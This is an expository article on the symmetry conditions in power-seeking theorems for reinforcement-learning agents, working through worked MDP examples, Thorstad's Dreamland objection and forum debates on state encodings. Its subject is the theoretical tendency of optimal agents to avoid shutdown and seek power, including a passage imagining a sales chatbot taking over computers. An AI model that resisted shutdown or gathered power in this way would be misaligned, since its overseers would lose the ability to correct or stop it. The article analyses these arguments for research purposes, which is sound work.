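# The symmetry condition in power-seeking theorems and how often environments meet it

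## What the power-seeking theorems say and where symmetry enters

Power-seeking theorems are results in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical reward. They state that in certain environments, most possible reward functions make it optimal for a reward-maximizing agent to keep its options open and, in particular, to avoid shutdown. People who worry about advanced AI cite these theorems because they appear to turn an old informal argument into a proof. But each theorem assumes a symmetry condition that not every environment meets. Under some relabelling of the states, everything the agent can do after one choice must be among the things it can do after another.

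### The informal argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection and acquiring resources. A drive here is a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the case for self-protection using the example of a chess robot. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

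The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". Some things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, and so, Bostrom concluded, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the "and so". That a thing would help with many goals is one claim, and that agents will go after it is another. (Money would help with most of what a person wants, and most people still don't rob banks.)

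Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of the thesis. They were responding to Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, who had argued in 2019 that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and therefore has no survival instinct to make it domineering. Turner and colleagues reply that no instinct is needed, because the tendency comes from the structure of the environment. They assume that agents are optimal, which closes the gap that Thorstad points to, since an optimal agent does whatever best serves its reward function. The theorems therefore cover only optimal behaviour, and only in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Turner has since added a note to an early exposition, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to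 alignment".

### Environments, policies and visits

The theorems model an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. An MDP usually also includes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. An MDP whose reward function is left unspecified is called a *rewardless MDP*.

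A small example has five states. At *start* the agent either takes candy or waits. If it waits, it then chooses between chocolate and a hug. Candy, chocolate and hug are *terminal states*, which the agent can never leave. The wider term *1-cycle* covers any state in which the agent can stay for ever, including states it could leave, such as the middle of a room where a robot may idle.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state. From the start of the candy environment, the agent has only three courses of action: take candy, wait and take chocolate, or wait and take the hug.

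A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the *discount rate*. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. A policy's *visit distribution* gives each state the sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the agent is there, or the expected sum if the environment is random. At γ = 0.9, the candy policy has 1 for start and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for candy. The policy that waits and takes chocolate has 1 for start, 0.9 for wait and 8.1 for chocolate. The entries add up to 10 for both policies.

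The value of a policy is then the sum, over all states, of each state's entry times its reward. A reward function therefore affects an option's value only through the option's visit distribution. To compare two actions, one can ignore the arrows in the diagram and compare two sets of vectors.

As γ approaches 1, the tallies grow without bound. Multiplying them by 1 − γ before taking the limit keeps them finite. The result is the *recurrent state distribution*, or RSD, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The candy policy's RSD is 1 on *candy* and 0 on every other state. An agent that alternated forever between two states would have an RSD of one half on each. States the agent only passes through on the way get zero weight, so at γ = 1 the rewards of *start* and *wait* don't matter, and a policy is optimal if it has the highest long-run average reward.

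### The swap argument

A reward function *favours* one action over another when the first is strictly better under it. In the candy environment at γ = 1, a reward function favours candy exactly when it gives candy a higher reward than both chocolate and the hug.

Swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate turns any reward function that favours candy into one that favours waiting. For instance, a function that gives candy 3, chocolate 2 and the hug 1 becomes one that gives chocolate 3, candy 2 and the hug 1. This works for any numbers, because if candy has the highest reward before the swap, chocolate has the highest after it. Two different candy-favouring functions cannot become the same waiting-favouring one, because repeating the swap restores the original function. Each function that favours candy therefore has its own partner that favours waiting, so at least as many functions favour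 waiting as favour candy.

With three distinct rewards one can simply list the cases:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Optimal at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | take candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | take candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | wait |

The exchange is an example of an *involution*, a relabelling that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone. (Moving candy's reward to chocolate, chocolate's to the hug and the hug's to candy is a relabelling too, but not an involution, because doing it twice does not undo it.)

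Because there are infinitely many reward functions, Turner and colleagues define "at least as numerous" by counting within *orbits*. The orbit of a reward function consists of all the functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. If the five states have five distinct rewards, the orbit has 120 members, of which 40 favour candy and 80 favour waiting. A function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the others has an orbit of five members. One favours candy, two favour waiting, and the two with the 1 on *start* or *wait* favour neither.

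In these theorems, *most* reward functions favour the first action over the second when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows ties, but stronger because it must hold within each orbit, and so among the rearrangements of every reward function, however benign.

It is also only a count. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Thorstad develops this into a full objection, arguing that an agent maximises its own values, so how rearranged versions of those values would rank its actions reveals little about what it will do. The objection concerns what can be inferred from the mathematics, not whether the mathematics is correct.

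The general proof is the candy argument with sets in place of single treats. Let A be the set of RSDs available after the first action and B the set available after the second. Suppose that some involution φ carries every member of B to a member of A, with all the numbers matching. A then contains an *exact copy* of B. Write best(A, r) for the highest average reward that A offers under the reward function r, and φr for r with its rewards moved around by φ. If r favours the second action, so that best(B, r) > best(A, r), then

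best(A, φr) ≥ best(φB, φr) = best(B, r) > best(A, r) ≥ best(φB, r) = best(B, φr).

Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that φr favours the first action. Both "≥" signs hold because A contains φB. The left equality holds because applying φ to both the states and the rewards leaves every total unchanged. The right equality requires φ to be its own inverse, which is why the theorems require an involution rather than just any relabelling.

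Symmetry enters only at this step. The same argument works for γ below 1 with visit distributions in place of RSDs. The published theorems add side conditions so that what the agent could do by taking some third action does not affect the comparison.

### POWER, and the eight-state example

The theorems also use an action's *optimality probability*, which is the chance that the action is optimal under a reward function drawn at random from a given distribution. If each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, then at γ = 1 candy has an optimality probability of 1/3 and waiting has 2/3, because each of three such draws is equally likely to be the highest.

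*POWER*, in capitals to keep it apart from the ordinary word, belongs to states rather than actions. It measures how well an agent can expect to do from a state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [optimal value from s − reward at s].

The present state's reward is subtracted because the agent collects it whatever it does next, and the factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. Under uniform rewards, the expected maximum of n draws is n/(n + 1). The agent's POWER is therefore 2/3 at *wait*, where it can secure the better of two draws, and 1/2 at *candy*, where it gets only one.

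The definitions of POWER and optimality don't guarantee that optimal agents move towards high POWER. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. For most reward functions there, the second action is optimal (with probability 2/3, against 1/3 for the first).

The paper's running example has eight states: a start, a shutdown state, and two rooms of three states each.

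| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | shutdown, left entry, right entry |
| Shutdown | shutdown only |
| Left entry | left upper, left lower |
| Left upper | left lower only |
| Left lower | left lower, left upper |
| Right entry | right upper, right lower |
| Right upper | right upper, right lower |
| Right lower | right lower, right upper |

The only difference between the rooms is that the agent can stay in the upper right state but must step down from the upper left state before it can come back to it. The agent cannot return to the start from either room.

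Under uniform rewards the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, as candy did, and the lower right state has 2/3, because from there the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward. The lower left state has 7/12, because at γ = 1 an agent there can stay put or alternate between the two states, so it gets the greater of the lower state's reward and the average of the two rewards.

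Thorstad illustrates the swaps in this environment with a reward function that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to the upper and lower left states, 1 to the upper and lower right states, and 0 to the other three. A patient agent with this reward function shuts itself down. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of a state worth 1 makes the agent go right, and swapping it instead with that of a state worth 2 makes the agent go left.

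Considering several swaps gives a better bound than considering one. At γ = 1, any reward function that favours shutdown must give it more reward than each of the three other 1-cycles (lower left, upper right, lower right). Swapping shutdown's reward with each of theirs separately produces three different functions that favour staying on, and no two shutdown-favouring functions produce the same one. So at most a quarter of each orbit favours shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves the corresponding lower bound of three quarters for avoiding the shutdown state, where the 2021 paper had proved one half.

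The results for the eight states compare two states at a time. For most reward distributions, the lower right state has at least as much POWER as the lower left one, and for most, the lower left state has at least as much as shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that this doesn't imply that most distributions put all three in that order. The members of an orbit that agree with one comparison need not be the ones that agree with the other.

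### A copy is not a symmetry of the whole environment

The "certain environmental symmetries" mentioned in the abstract of the published paper are one-way relations between parts of an environment. In the eight-state environment, everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, but the right also has options with no counterpart on the left. The theorems don't require the whole environment to be symmetric, which would mean that its states could be relabelled without changing any transition, much as a noughts-and-crosses board can be mirrored without changing the game. The eight-state environment lacks this symmetry between left and right, because swapping the two rooms state for state gives the upper left state a loop and removes one from the upper right state.

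Perfect symmetry would spoil the result. If the two rooms were identical, each would contain a copy of the other, so the swap argument would work in both directions and the two sides would tie in every orbit. The interesting half of the theorems concerns options outside the copy. Turner and colleagues show that if the larger set contains such an option, and it is strictly best for some reward function, then the reverse "most" statement is false.

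The relabelling need not preserve the layout of the environment either. In the candy example, it swaps candy, which is one step from the start, with chocolate, which is two steps away. This works at γ = 1 because RSDs don't include the steps taken along the way. At γ = 0.9 the copy fails. Candy has a discounted visit count of 9, while chocolate has 8.1, with another 0.9 on *wait*, so no relabelling can make the two lists of counts match.

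### What follows when there is no copy

The symmetry condition is sufficient but not necessary. An exact copy, together with the side conditions, guarantees the conclusion. Without an exact copy, this particular proof doesn't apply, and the conclusion may or may not hold.

It can hold. Alter the candy environment so that the candy action instead tosses a fair coin and leaves the agent for ever with either chocolate or a hug, while waiting still lets the agent choose. At γ = 1 waiting is at least as good under every reward function there is, since the larger of two numbers is never below their average. But the coin toss has an RSD of one half on chocolate and one half on the hug, and the RSDs after waiting are all chocolate or all hug. No relabelling turns the one into either of the others, so there is no exact copy. (The RSDs that Turner and colleagues list for their eight-state example come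 from deterministic policies. Admit policies that toss coins of their own and the copy comes back, which is a fair warning of how much can hang on the way one writes the options down.)

The "most" statement can also fail. In the original candy environment with γ = 1/2, candy is worth its own reward per unit of discounted time after the start, and waiting is worth half the reward of *wait* plus half the greater of the chocolate and hug rewards. The five rewards 0, 91, 97, 99 and 100 can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. Candy is strictly better in 70 of them and waiting in 50. These assignments form one orbit, and a single orbit in which most assignments favor candy is enough to make the statement false at this discount rate.

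But under independent uniform rewards at the same γ, waiting is still more likely to be optimal. The chance that a uniform draw for candy exceeds a number x between 0 and 1 is 1 − x, and the value of waiting averages half of 1/2 plus half of 2/3, or 7/12. So candy is optimal with probability 5/12 and waiting with probability 7/12. The two calculations share the same environment, missing copy and discount rate, and differ only in the reward distribution.

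## Writing an environment down: how the choice of states creates or removes symmetry

Checking an environment for an exact copy requires a list of its states and actions, and the choice of list can determine the result. Suppose γ = 1 and a robot can reach four terminal states, either powering down or parking permanently in one of three rooms. Under independent uniform rewards, powering down is optimal with probability 1/4, for the same reason that candy was optimal with probability 1/3.

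Now suppose that before powering down the robot can leave the lights on or off and the door open, shut or ajar, and that the modeller counts each combination as a separate state. Six of the nine terminal states are then "off" states, and powering down is optimal with probability 6/9. The symmetry also reverses, because the six off states now contain a copy of the three rooms, whereas previously the rooms contained a copy of the single off state. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions therefore favour powering down as favour parking.

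Both models describe the same house, but the modeller recorded the lights and the door only when the robot was off. If the modeller also records them when the robot is parked, there are eighteen parked states and six off states, and the probability returns to 6/24, or 1/4. Extra detail doesn't change the probability here as long as it is added to the parked and off states equally.

The 6/9 figure also depends on the assumptions that the robot picks the combination and that the six rewards are independent of one another. Dropping either assumption changes the figure substantially.

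| How the model treats "off" | Probability that powering down is optimal |
|---|---|
| One state | 0.25 |
| Six states, robot picks, independent rewards | 0.67 |
| Six states, robot picks, rewards half shared | 0.36 |
| Six states, robot picks, rewards nine-tenths shared | 0.26 |
| Six states, chance picks, independent rewards | 0.15 |

"Half shared" means that each off state's reward is the average of one uniform draw common to all six and one separate draw for that state. "Nine-tenths shared" puts 90% of the weight on the common draw. In the last row, the robot can expect only the average of the six rewards, which seldom exceeds the best of three.

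The "most" statement does not account for the sharing, because each orbit also contains the functions that scatter the six similar rewards across the house. The theorem therefore still implies that most reward functions favour powering down in the nine-tenths case, where the probability is about one in four. When chance picks, there is no exact copy in either direction, and the count can again disagree with the probability. Of the reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, six favour powering down and three favour a room.

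### Dreamland

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, pointed out that the counting argument against shutdown relies on modelling shutdown as a single state. The 2026 paper develops this point into the Dreamland Problem, in which Thorstad replaces the shutdown state of the eight-state environment with a region called Dreamland. From any state in Dreamland, the agent can stay put or move to any other in one step, but it can never leave the region. If Dreamland is large enough, the agent's options there include a copy of its options in either room. The theorem that ranked each room above shutdown then ranks Dreamland above each room, at every discount rate. If the states of Dreamland represent harmless internal processes, the theorem implies that most agents will withdraw into those processes.

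Dreamland needs only three states to be large enough. Its entry state can be matched with the right entry, and its other two states with the upper and lower right states. Every course of action in the right room then has a counterpart in Dreamland, which also lets the agent stay at the entry forever, as the right room does not. At γ = 1 under independent uniform rewards, the original shutdown state is optimal with probability of about 0.24. A three-state Dreamland raises that probability to 0.49, and a ten-state one raises it to 0.76.

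Thorstad offers Turner and colleagues two responses and thinks that each has drawbacks. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat is not "durable", meaning that it is easy to fix, because designers can teach their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the ruse, notice that the states of Dreamland are all much alike, and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second response, but argues that it abandons the style of counting that led to the conclusion that agents avoid shutdown.

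Accepting the conclusion seems cheaper than Thorstad allows. A designer has one particular reward function to worry about, not its whole orbit. An agent that gets its reward from a factory's output gets nothing for counting sheep, and a bigger Dreamland won't tempt it. So someone can agree that most reward functions favour Dreamland and still deny that it is a safeguard. (They then can't treat the original theorem as a forecast about a particular agent either, which is close to Thorstad's separate objection about permuted goals.)

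The other answer keeps the counting argument but applies it to a smaller class of reward functions. If an agent values every state in Dreamland equally, one can merge those states into one without changing the value of any policy, and the probability under uniform rewards goes back to 0.24. But Thorstad is right that this loses something, because the count now depends on a premise about what the agent cares about. Somebody has to argue that reward varies between the upper and lower right states but not within Dreamland, since this can't be read off a state diagram.

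### Logs and transcripts

Recording the agent's past actions in the state can have a similar effect to adding Dreamland, without giving the agent anything new to do. A forum commenter called Ofer made this argument earlier to Turner (TurnTrout) in *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Suppose a student writes about every action they take in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. No two sequences of actions then lead to the same state. The state diagram becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every fork and a self-loop at the end of every path. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, all the states the agent can reach at a given step have equal POWER.

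Adding a record of past actions to the state can change an environment's symmetry, as a machine with two buttons shows. The agent pushes red or green, twice. Pushing red first turns the machine off, so the second push does nothing, while pushing green first leaves a choice of two outcomes. There are three terminal states, and under uniform rewards at γ = 1, red is the optimal first push with probability 1/3. If the state also includes a log of both pushes, even when the machine is off, "off" splits into red-red and red-green. There are then four terminal states, and the probability rises to 1/2. POWER after pushing red first rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as after pushing green. The environment still passes the test for an exact copy, but it now passes in both directions, so the two first pushes tie.

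The argument requires the log to keep recording after the machine is off. If the blog stops when the student dies, one branch of the tree stops too. Ofer acknowledged in the comments under *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* that where an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment, the diagram is never a regular tree and the argument does not apply. But Ofer did not think the remaining cases were contrived. A state that specifies the location of every atom may well record the agent's past actions as the blog does, because different actions leave different traces.

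Some environments need history in the state anyway. When what happens next depends on the last n steps, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* converts the environment into an equivalent MDP. The usual way to do this is to include the last n observations in the state. This has a much milder effect than including a full log, because once the machine has been off for n steps, those observations are all "off" and there is a single terminal state again.

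Ofer's other example is a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that the customer and the bot have written so far. If that includes messages the bot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the transcripts keep branching and POWER is equal across them. Suppose the bot has ten possible replies in each of three turns, the customer's answers are predictable, and the customer leaves at once if the opening reply is an insult. If the transcript continues regardless, 100 of the 1,000 final transcripts begin with the insult, so under uniform rewards at γ = 1 the insult is the optimal opening with probability 1/10, like every other reply. If the episode ends when the customer leaves, the insult leads to only one of 901 final transcripts.

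Turner agreed that POWER is constant in the first version and saw no problem with it, since no action there serves most reward functions. Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable bot might hack the customer, gain control over resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this implicitly replaces a model of the text with a model of the world. In the text model, nothing that happens to the customer changes which strings the bot can write. Ofer then proposed a state that lists every atom on an Earth-like planet, with the bot's strings appearing in it as if by magic. Turner answered that if each sequence of strings still leads to its own state, this is the same regular tree with a more suggestive description.

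They were partly arguing about different claims. Ofer meant one reward function, the customer's total payments, and taking over the world's computers might well be optimal for it. Turner meant most reward functions over the model's states. Both can be right. In a regular tree, it is no longer true that most reward functions favor seeking power, but a badly chosen objective is just as dangerous as before.

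### Who decides what the states are

Turner's general answer is the post *MDPs are not subjective*, which rejects Turner's earlier view that the theorems depend on subjective modelling decisions. Anyone who trains a policy has to choose how to encode its observations and actions. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and the latest action, those encodings and the dynamics of the world determine the MDP. The suggestion that the "game over" state in Pac-Man is secretly 5 googolplex different states is a checkable claim about the encoding, and it is false. It also implies that somebody could write reward functions that distinguish all those states. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies really would tend to die immediately, because doing so would give them so many choices.

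Adam Shimi, commenting under the forum version, agreed with the conclusion but was unconvinced by the reasons. Shimi argued that the subjectivity has only moved to the choice of encoding. One could encode the game with just three states (the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after), and then avoiding the ghost would keep no more options open than dying does. Shimi thought practical pressures narrow the choice. People want models simple enough to use, which pushes towards fewer states and rules out the blog, but they also want agents that perform well, which pushes towards more states and rules out the three-state game. Shimi guessed that models near an acceptable compromise are mostly similar and probably lead to the same conclusion about power-seeking.

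Turner allowed for more than one correct encoding. Turner's procedure is to take the underlying environment, consider the encodings that designers might supply, fix a distribution over the goals they would likely assign under each one, and see what the theory predicts. Nobody has to run an agent to do this, which matters if the aim is to avoid building a dangerous one. Turner thought it plausible, but did not yet claim, that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice.

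Turner's argument is the stronger one when a system's encoding is known, because the modeller can look up the states. For a system that nobody has built yet, the modeller can only hope that reasonable encodings agree, and the example of the robot in the house shows how much two innocent-looking encodings can differ. Shutdown is also awkward for Turner's recipe, because an encoding covers the observations that a running policy receives, and a machine that is off receives none. Ofer raised a version of this problem by asking what the transition function looks like when the computer that runs the agent is down. The modeller has to choose a convention for what comes after shutdown, and the count depends on that choice.

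Turner had been more conciliatory in the earlier exchange. Turner suggested that, for an agent that plans in the real world, one would probably want to describe states using the concepts in the agent's learned world model, which are much harder to look up than an input format. Turner also conceded that the results depend to some extent on modelling choices, and advised checking that the conclusion holds under all the plausible ones.

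### Checks for the modeller

To follow that advice, the modeller can start by asking, for each distinction between states, whether any reward function under consideration would depend on it. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), which builds MDPs out of an agent's past observations, rewards and actions, maps histories "not worth being distinguished" to the same state. For present purposes, two states can be safely merged when every reward function under consideration gives them the same reward and every action leads from both to the same places with the same probabilities, because merging them then changes no policy's value. If merging does change the verdict, the original verdict came from the number of labels. The student's blog can be dropped under this test as long as nobody rewards blogging. A chatbot's transcript may have to stay, because its designers may well reward particular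 wording.

The modeller should next work out how many states "off" covers by writing down everything that could differ after shutdown, such as the robot's position, the contents of its memory and the condition of the room. There are often many such states. In the Pac-Man example of Turner and colleagues, the "game over" state shows the final configuration, so there is a separate game-over state for each configuration in which Pac-Man can die. Differences that the agent cannot control belong in the transition probabilities, where they give it no extra options. The modeller should record any remaining difference for the parked robot as well as for the one that is off.

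The modeller can then vary the number of off states. With k off states and m other terminal states, all within the agent's choice and with independent uniform rewards, shutting down is optimal at γ = 1 with probability k/(k + m), so the verdict flips once k exceeds m. If there are three parked states, a fourth off state flips it. If there are several thousand, a critic would have to find several thousand ways of being off that the agent can choose between and that differ in reward under somebody's reward function. It is useful to report this break-even number with the verdict, and to repeat the calculation with partly shared rewards, since off states that differ only in the position of a door probably earn much the same reward. In the nine-tenths case, splitting "off" into six reversed the "most" statement but moved the probability by about one percentage point. A modeller who has good reason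 to think the rewards are that similar should rely on the probability rather than the "most" statement.

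## Checking for an exact copy when future reward is discounted

Once the modeller has chosen a list of states, checking for an exact copy takes a finite number of steps. Turner and colleagues prove two results that cover agents that discount future reward. Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, and Proposition 6.9 compares two actions. Both have a demanding requirement that a single relabelling work at every discount rate.

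### The two propositions

F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from state s, each treated as a function of γ. A visit distribution is *dominated* if no reward function makes it strictly better than every other member of F(s) at any γ between 0 and 1. For example, if an agent can settle in either of two neighbouring states, alternating between them for ever is dominated, because settling in the better one is never worse. F_nd(s) is F(s) without its dominated members.

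Proposition 6.6 applies when F(s) contains an exact copy of F_nd(s′). In that case, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded reward distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1. "Most" is defined as before, except that a whole distribution is shuffled among the states instead of a single reward function. The earlier definition is the special case where the distribution puts all its weight on one reward function. If F_nd(s) also has a member outside the copy, then it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most of these distributions, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

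Proposition 6.9 concerns two actions, a and a′, at the same state s. Write F(s | a) for the visit distributions of policies that take a at s. The proposition supposes that F(s | a) contains an exact copy of F(s | a′), and it draws two conclusions, each with its own side condition:

- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then for most bounded reward distributions the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high after a as after a′.
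- If the agent at s can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking a or a′ (or an action with identical transition probabilities), then for most reward distributions a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′.

Both conclusions hold at every γ from 0 to 1. If some member of F(s | a) lies outside the copy and is not dominated within F(s), the reverse statements are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

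As a procedure, this comes to five steps.

1. List the visit distributions after each action.
2. Cross out the dominated ones on the smaller side, and only there.
3. Look for an involution that carries what is left of the smaller list into the larger one.
4. Check the side conditions on reachability.
5. Look for an option on the larger side that lies outside the copy and that some reward function makes strictly best.

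Proposition 6.6 permits the second step outright. Proposition 6.9 as stated requires the full smaller list, but for questions about which action is optimal, Lemma E.49 in the paper's appendix permits the crossing-out, provided the involution leaves every state outside the two regions unchanged.

The form of the visit distributions narrows the search in the third step. Each distribution is a sum of powers of γ, one for each step, and two such sums agree at every γ only if they agree term by term. So the involution has to match each journey on the smaller side with a journey on the larger side that is in the corresponding state at every step. At step 0 both journeys are at s, so the involution must map s to itself. At step 1 it must pair the first state after a′ with the first state after a, and so on for later steps.

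### Running the check on eight states

We can compare going left with going right in the eight-state environment from the first section. Every journey into a room puts a weight of 1 on *start* and a weight of γ on that room's entry. The journeys differ in how they divide the remaining weight between the room's upper and lower states.

| After the entry | Weight on upper | Weight on lower | In the left room | In the right room |
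|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower for ever | 0 | γ²/(1−γ) | can be best | can be best |
| Lower first, then alternate | γ³/(1−γ²) | γ²/(1−γ²) | dominated | dominated |
| Upper once, then lower for ever | γ² | γ³/(1−γ) | dominated | dominated |
| Upper first, then alternate | γ²/(1−γ²) | γ³/(1−γ²) | can be best | dominated |
| Upper for ever | γ²/(1−γ) | 0 | impossible | can be best |
| Lower once, then upper for ever | γ³/(1−γ) | γ² | impossible | dominated |

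Eight states admit 764 involutions, if one counts the relabelling that changes nothing. *Start* has to stay put and the left entry has to pair with the right entry, so the only open question is which left state goes with which right one. That leaves two candidates. Pairing upper with upper and lower with lower carries all four left-hand journeys to right-hand ones. (So does pairing upper with lower, since the right room's two inner states are interchangeable.)

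The fourth row shows why one may remove dominated journeys only from the smaller side. In the left room, the agent can't stay in the upper state, so when that state has the higher reward, the best it can do is start there and alternate. In the right room, the same journey is dominated. Someone who removed dominated journeys from both lists first would remove the journey that the left one has to match, and would wrongly conclude that there is no copy.

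The side conditions hold because the agent never returns to *start* and can enter each room only by its own door. Two right-hand journeys lie outside the copy. One of them, going to the upper state and staying there, is strictly best when that state's reward is high enough. So most reward functions favour right over left at every discount rate. The reverse is false when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

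Proposition 6.6 applies to the two lower states. From the lower left state, the agent has two visit distributions: 1/(1−γ) on that state, or 1/(1−γ²) there and γ/(1−γ²) on the upper left. The lower right state has counterparts of both, plus a third distribution with 1 on itself and γ/(1−γ) on the upper right. (Turner and colleagues omit the first step of this third vector in their remarks after the proposition, but their earlier list has it right.) The lower right state therefore has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. Under independent uniform rewards at γ = 0.9, its POWER is 0.667, compared with 0.588 for the lower left state.

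### One corridor too many

Adding a corridor between *start* and the right entry, a single state that the agent passes through and cannot stop in, leaves the right room unchanged, but the right side no longer contains an exact copy of the left. The journey that settles in the lower right state used to have weights of 1, γ and γ²/(1−γ), and it now has 1, γ, γ² and γ³/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, the final weight drops from 8.1 to 7.29. Settling in the lower left state still puts weight on only three states, while every journey to the right now covers at least four, so no relabelling can match them.

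The proof doesn't work without the copy, and the conclusion fails too. In the environment without the corridor, 28 reward functions give −1 to two states and 0 to all the others. Of these, 11 make only going right optimal and 6 make only going left optimal. Adding the corridor raises the total to 36, with 11 for right and 12 for left, because the corridor is one more state that can have reward −1. The "most" statement in favour of right must hold for every orbit, so this one orbit makes it false at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

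The opposite claim, that most reward functions favour left, is also false, because among the functions that give a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, four favour right and three favour left. Which action leads to the state with more POWER depends on the discount factor γ. Under independent uniform rewards, the next state after going right has POWER 1/2 + γ/6, and the next state after going left has POWER 1/2 + 1/(6(1+γ)). Right leads to more POWER once γ exceeds about 0.618. At γ = 0.9, the values are 0.65 for right and 0.588 for left.

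In other environments the conclusion still holds in full, as it did at γ = 1 for the coin toss between chocolate and a hug. That example carries over to discounted reward if the toss happens in a red room and the free choice in a blue one. There is still no exact copy, but because picking is never worse than tossing, a reward function can favour the red room only by giving the room itself more reward than the blue one. Swapping the two rooms' rewards makes that function favour blue. Most reward functions therefore favour blue at every discount rate, and this argument does not use Proposition 6.9.

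The corridor problem also occurs in environments that nobody has modified. In the original eight states, shutting down puts a weight of γ/(1−γ) on the shutdown state from the first step, while both rooms have an entry to get through first. So neither room contains a copy of shutdown, and Proposition 6.9 does not apply to the choice between shutting down and going into a room, which is the comparison people usually care about. Proposition 6.6 still ranks the lower state of either room above shutdown in POWER. If the modeller adds a *powering down* state, so that shutting down also takes two steps, the copy comes back. The extra step probably affects only whether this proof applies, since it would be odd for a conclusion about self-preservation to depend on whether shutting down takes one step or two.

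Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that both propositions need "hard-to-satisfy", and contrast them with their results for long-run average reward, which don't depend on the steps along the way.

### What the side conditions prevent

The formal statement is long, so people shorten it to something like "one action leads to a part of the environment that contains a copy of what the other leads to". Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, summarized it similarly in a newsletter, excluding only actions that leave the agent where it is. Ofer objected that this exclusion was too narrow, and Shah then gave a counterexample.

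Four states are in a row: Z, S, A, B. The agent begins at S. It can move both ways between Z and S, but only forwards from S to A and from A to B. It can also stay in any state.

After going to A, the agent can stay at A, or move on to B and stay there. After going to Z, it can stay at Z, or move to S and stay there, so matching A with Z and B with S gives every move after A a counterpart. The agent can also make other moves from S, so by the shortened statement, most reward functions should favour Z. But a very patient agent with independent uniform rewards heads for whichever of the four states has the highest reward. Going to A is optimal if that state is A or B, which has probability 1/2. Going to Z and staying at S are each optimal with probability 1/4.

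The naive match fails the actual test at the third step because it sends S to B, and the involution must leave S fixed. No other involution works either, because swapping states can't change how many states a journey covers. One journey through A covers three states, putting weight 1 on S, γ on A and γ²/(1−γ) on B. A policy that goes from S to Z does so every time it is at S, so the only journeys through Z are staying there and shuttling between Z and S. Neither covers more than two states. The second side condition also fails, because S can be reached through Z and the agent can also reach it by a third action, staying put.

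The proof relies on that condition because the proof rearranges rewards among the states reachable through a and a′, and the value of every other action must stay the same. If a third action also leads to any of those states, the rearrangement may change its value and make it optimal.

The first side condition prevents a different problem, which would arise if Z were treated as the smaller side. The list of journeys that go to Z from S omits the one that goes to Z, returns to S and then continues to A, because no fixed rule produces it. But an agent already at Z can walk to S and on to A. The list would therefore understate the options available from Z, and any comparison of POWER based on it would be worthless.

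The naive match is a correct application of Proposition 6.6 to the states Z and A, but it doesn't prove what it seemed to. As γ approaches 1, POWER under uniform rewards approaches 4/5 at Z and 2/3 at A, so going to Z does keep more options open. However, the agent at S already has all of those options, and it reaches most of them sooner by not going to Z. Shah changed the summary to require that the two actions lead to disjoint parts of the state space, which is a decent rule of thumb.

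### The vase

Turner and colleagues also apply Proposition 6.9 informally to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They write that the proposition "suggests" that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking the vase, because breaking it leaves the robot with fewer options. Ofer challenged an earlier version of the sentence, which lacked "immediately".

Ofer first pointed out that an agent whose reward doesn't depend on the vase has no reason to spare it. Turner replied that there are fewer ways for breaking it to be optimal. (Reward functions that are indifferent produce ties, which the definition of "most" allows.) Ofer then proposed an involution that flips the bit in each state recording whether the vase is broken. This pairs every reward function that gives more reward for an intact vase with one that gives more for a broken vase, so by that count neither group can be a majority.

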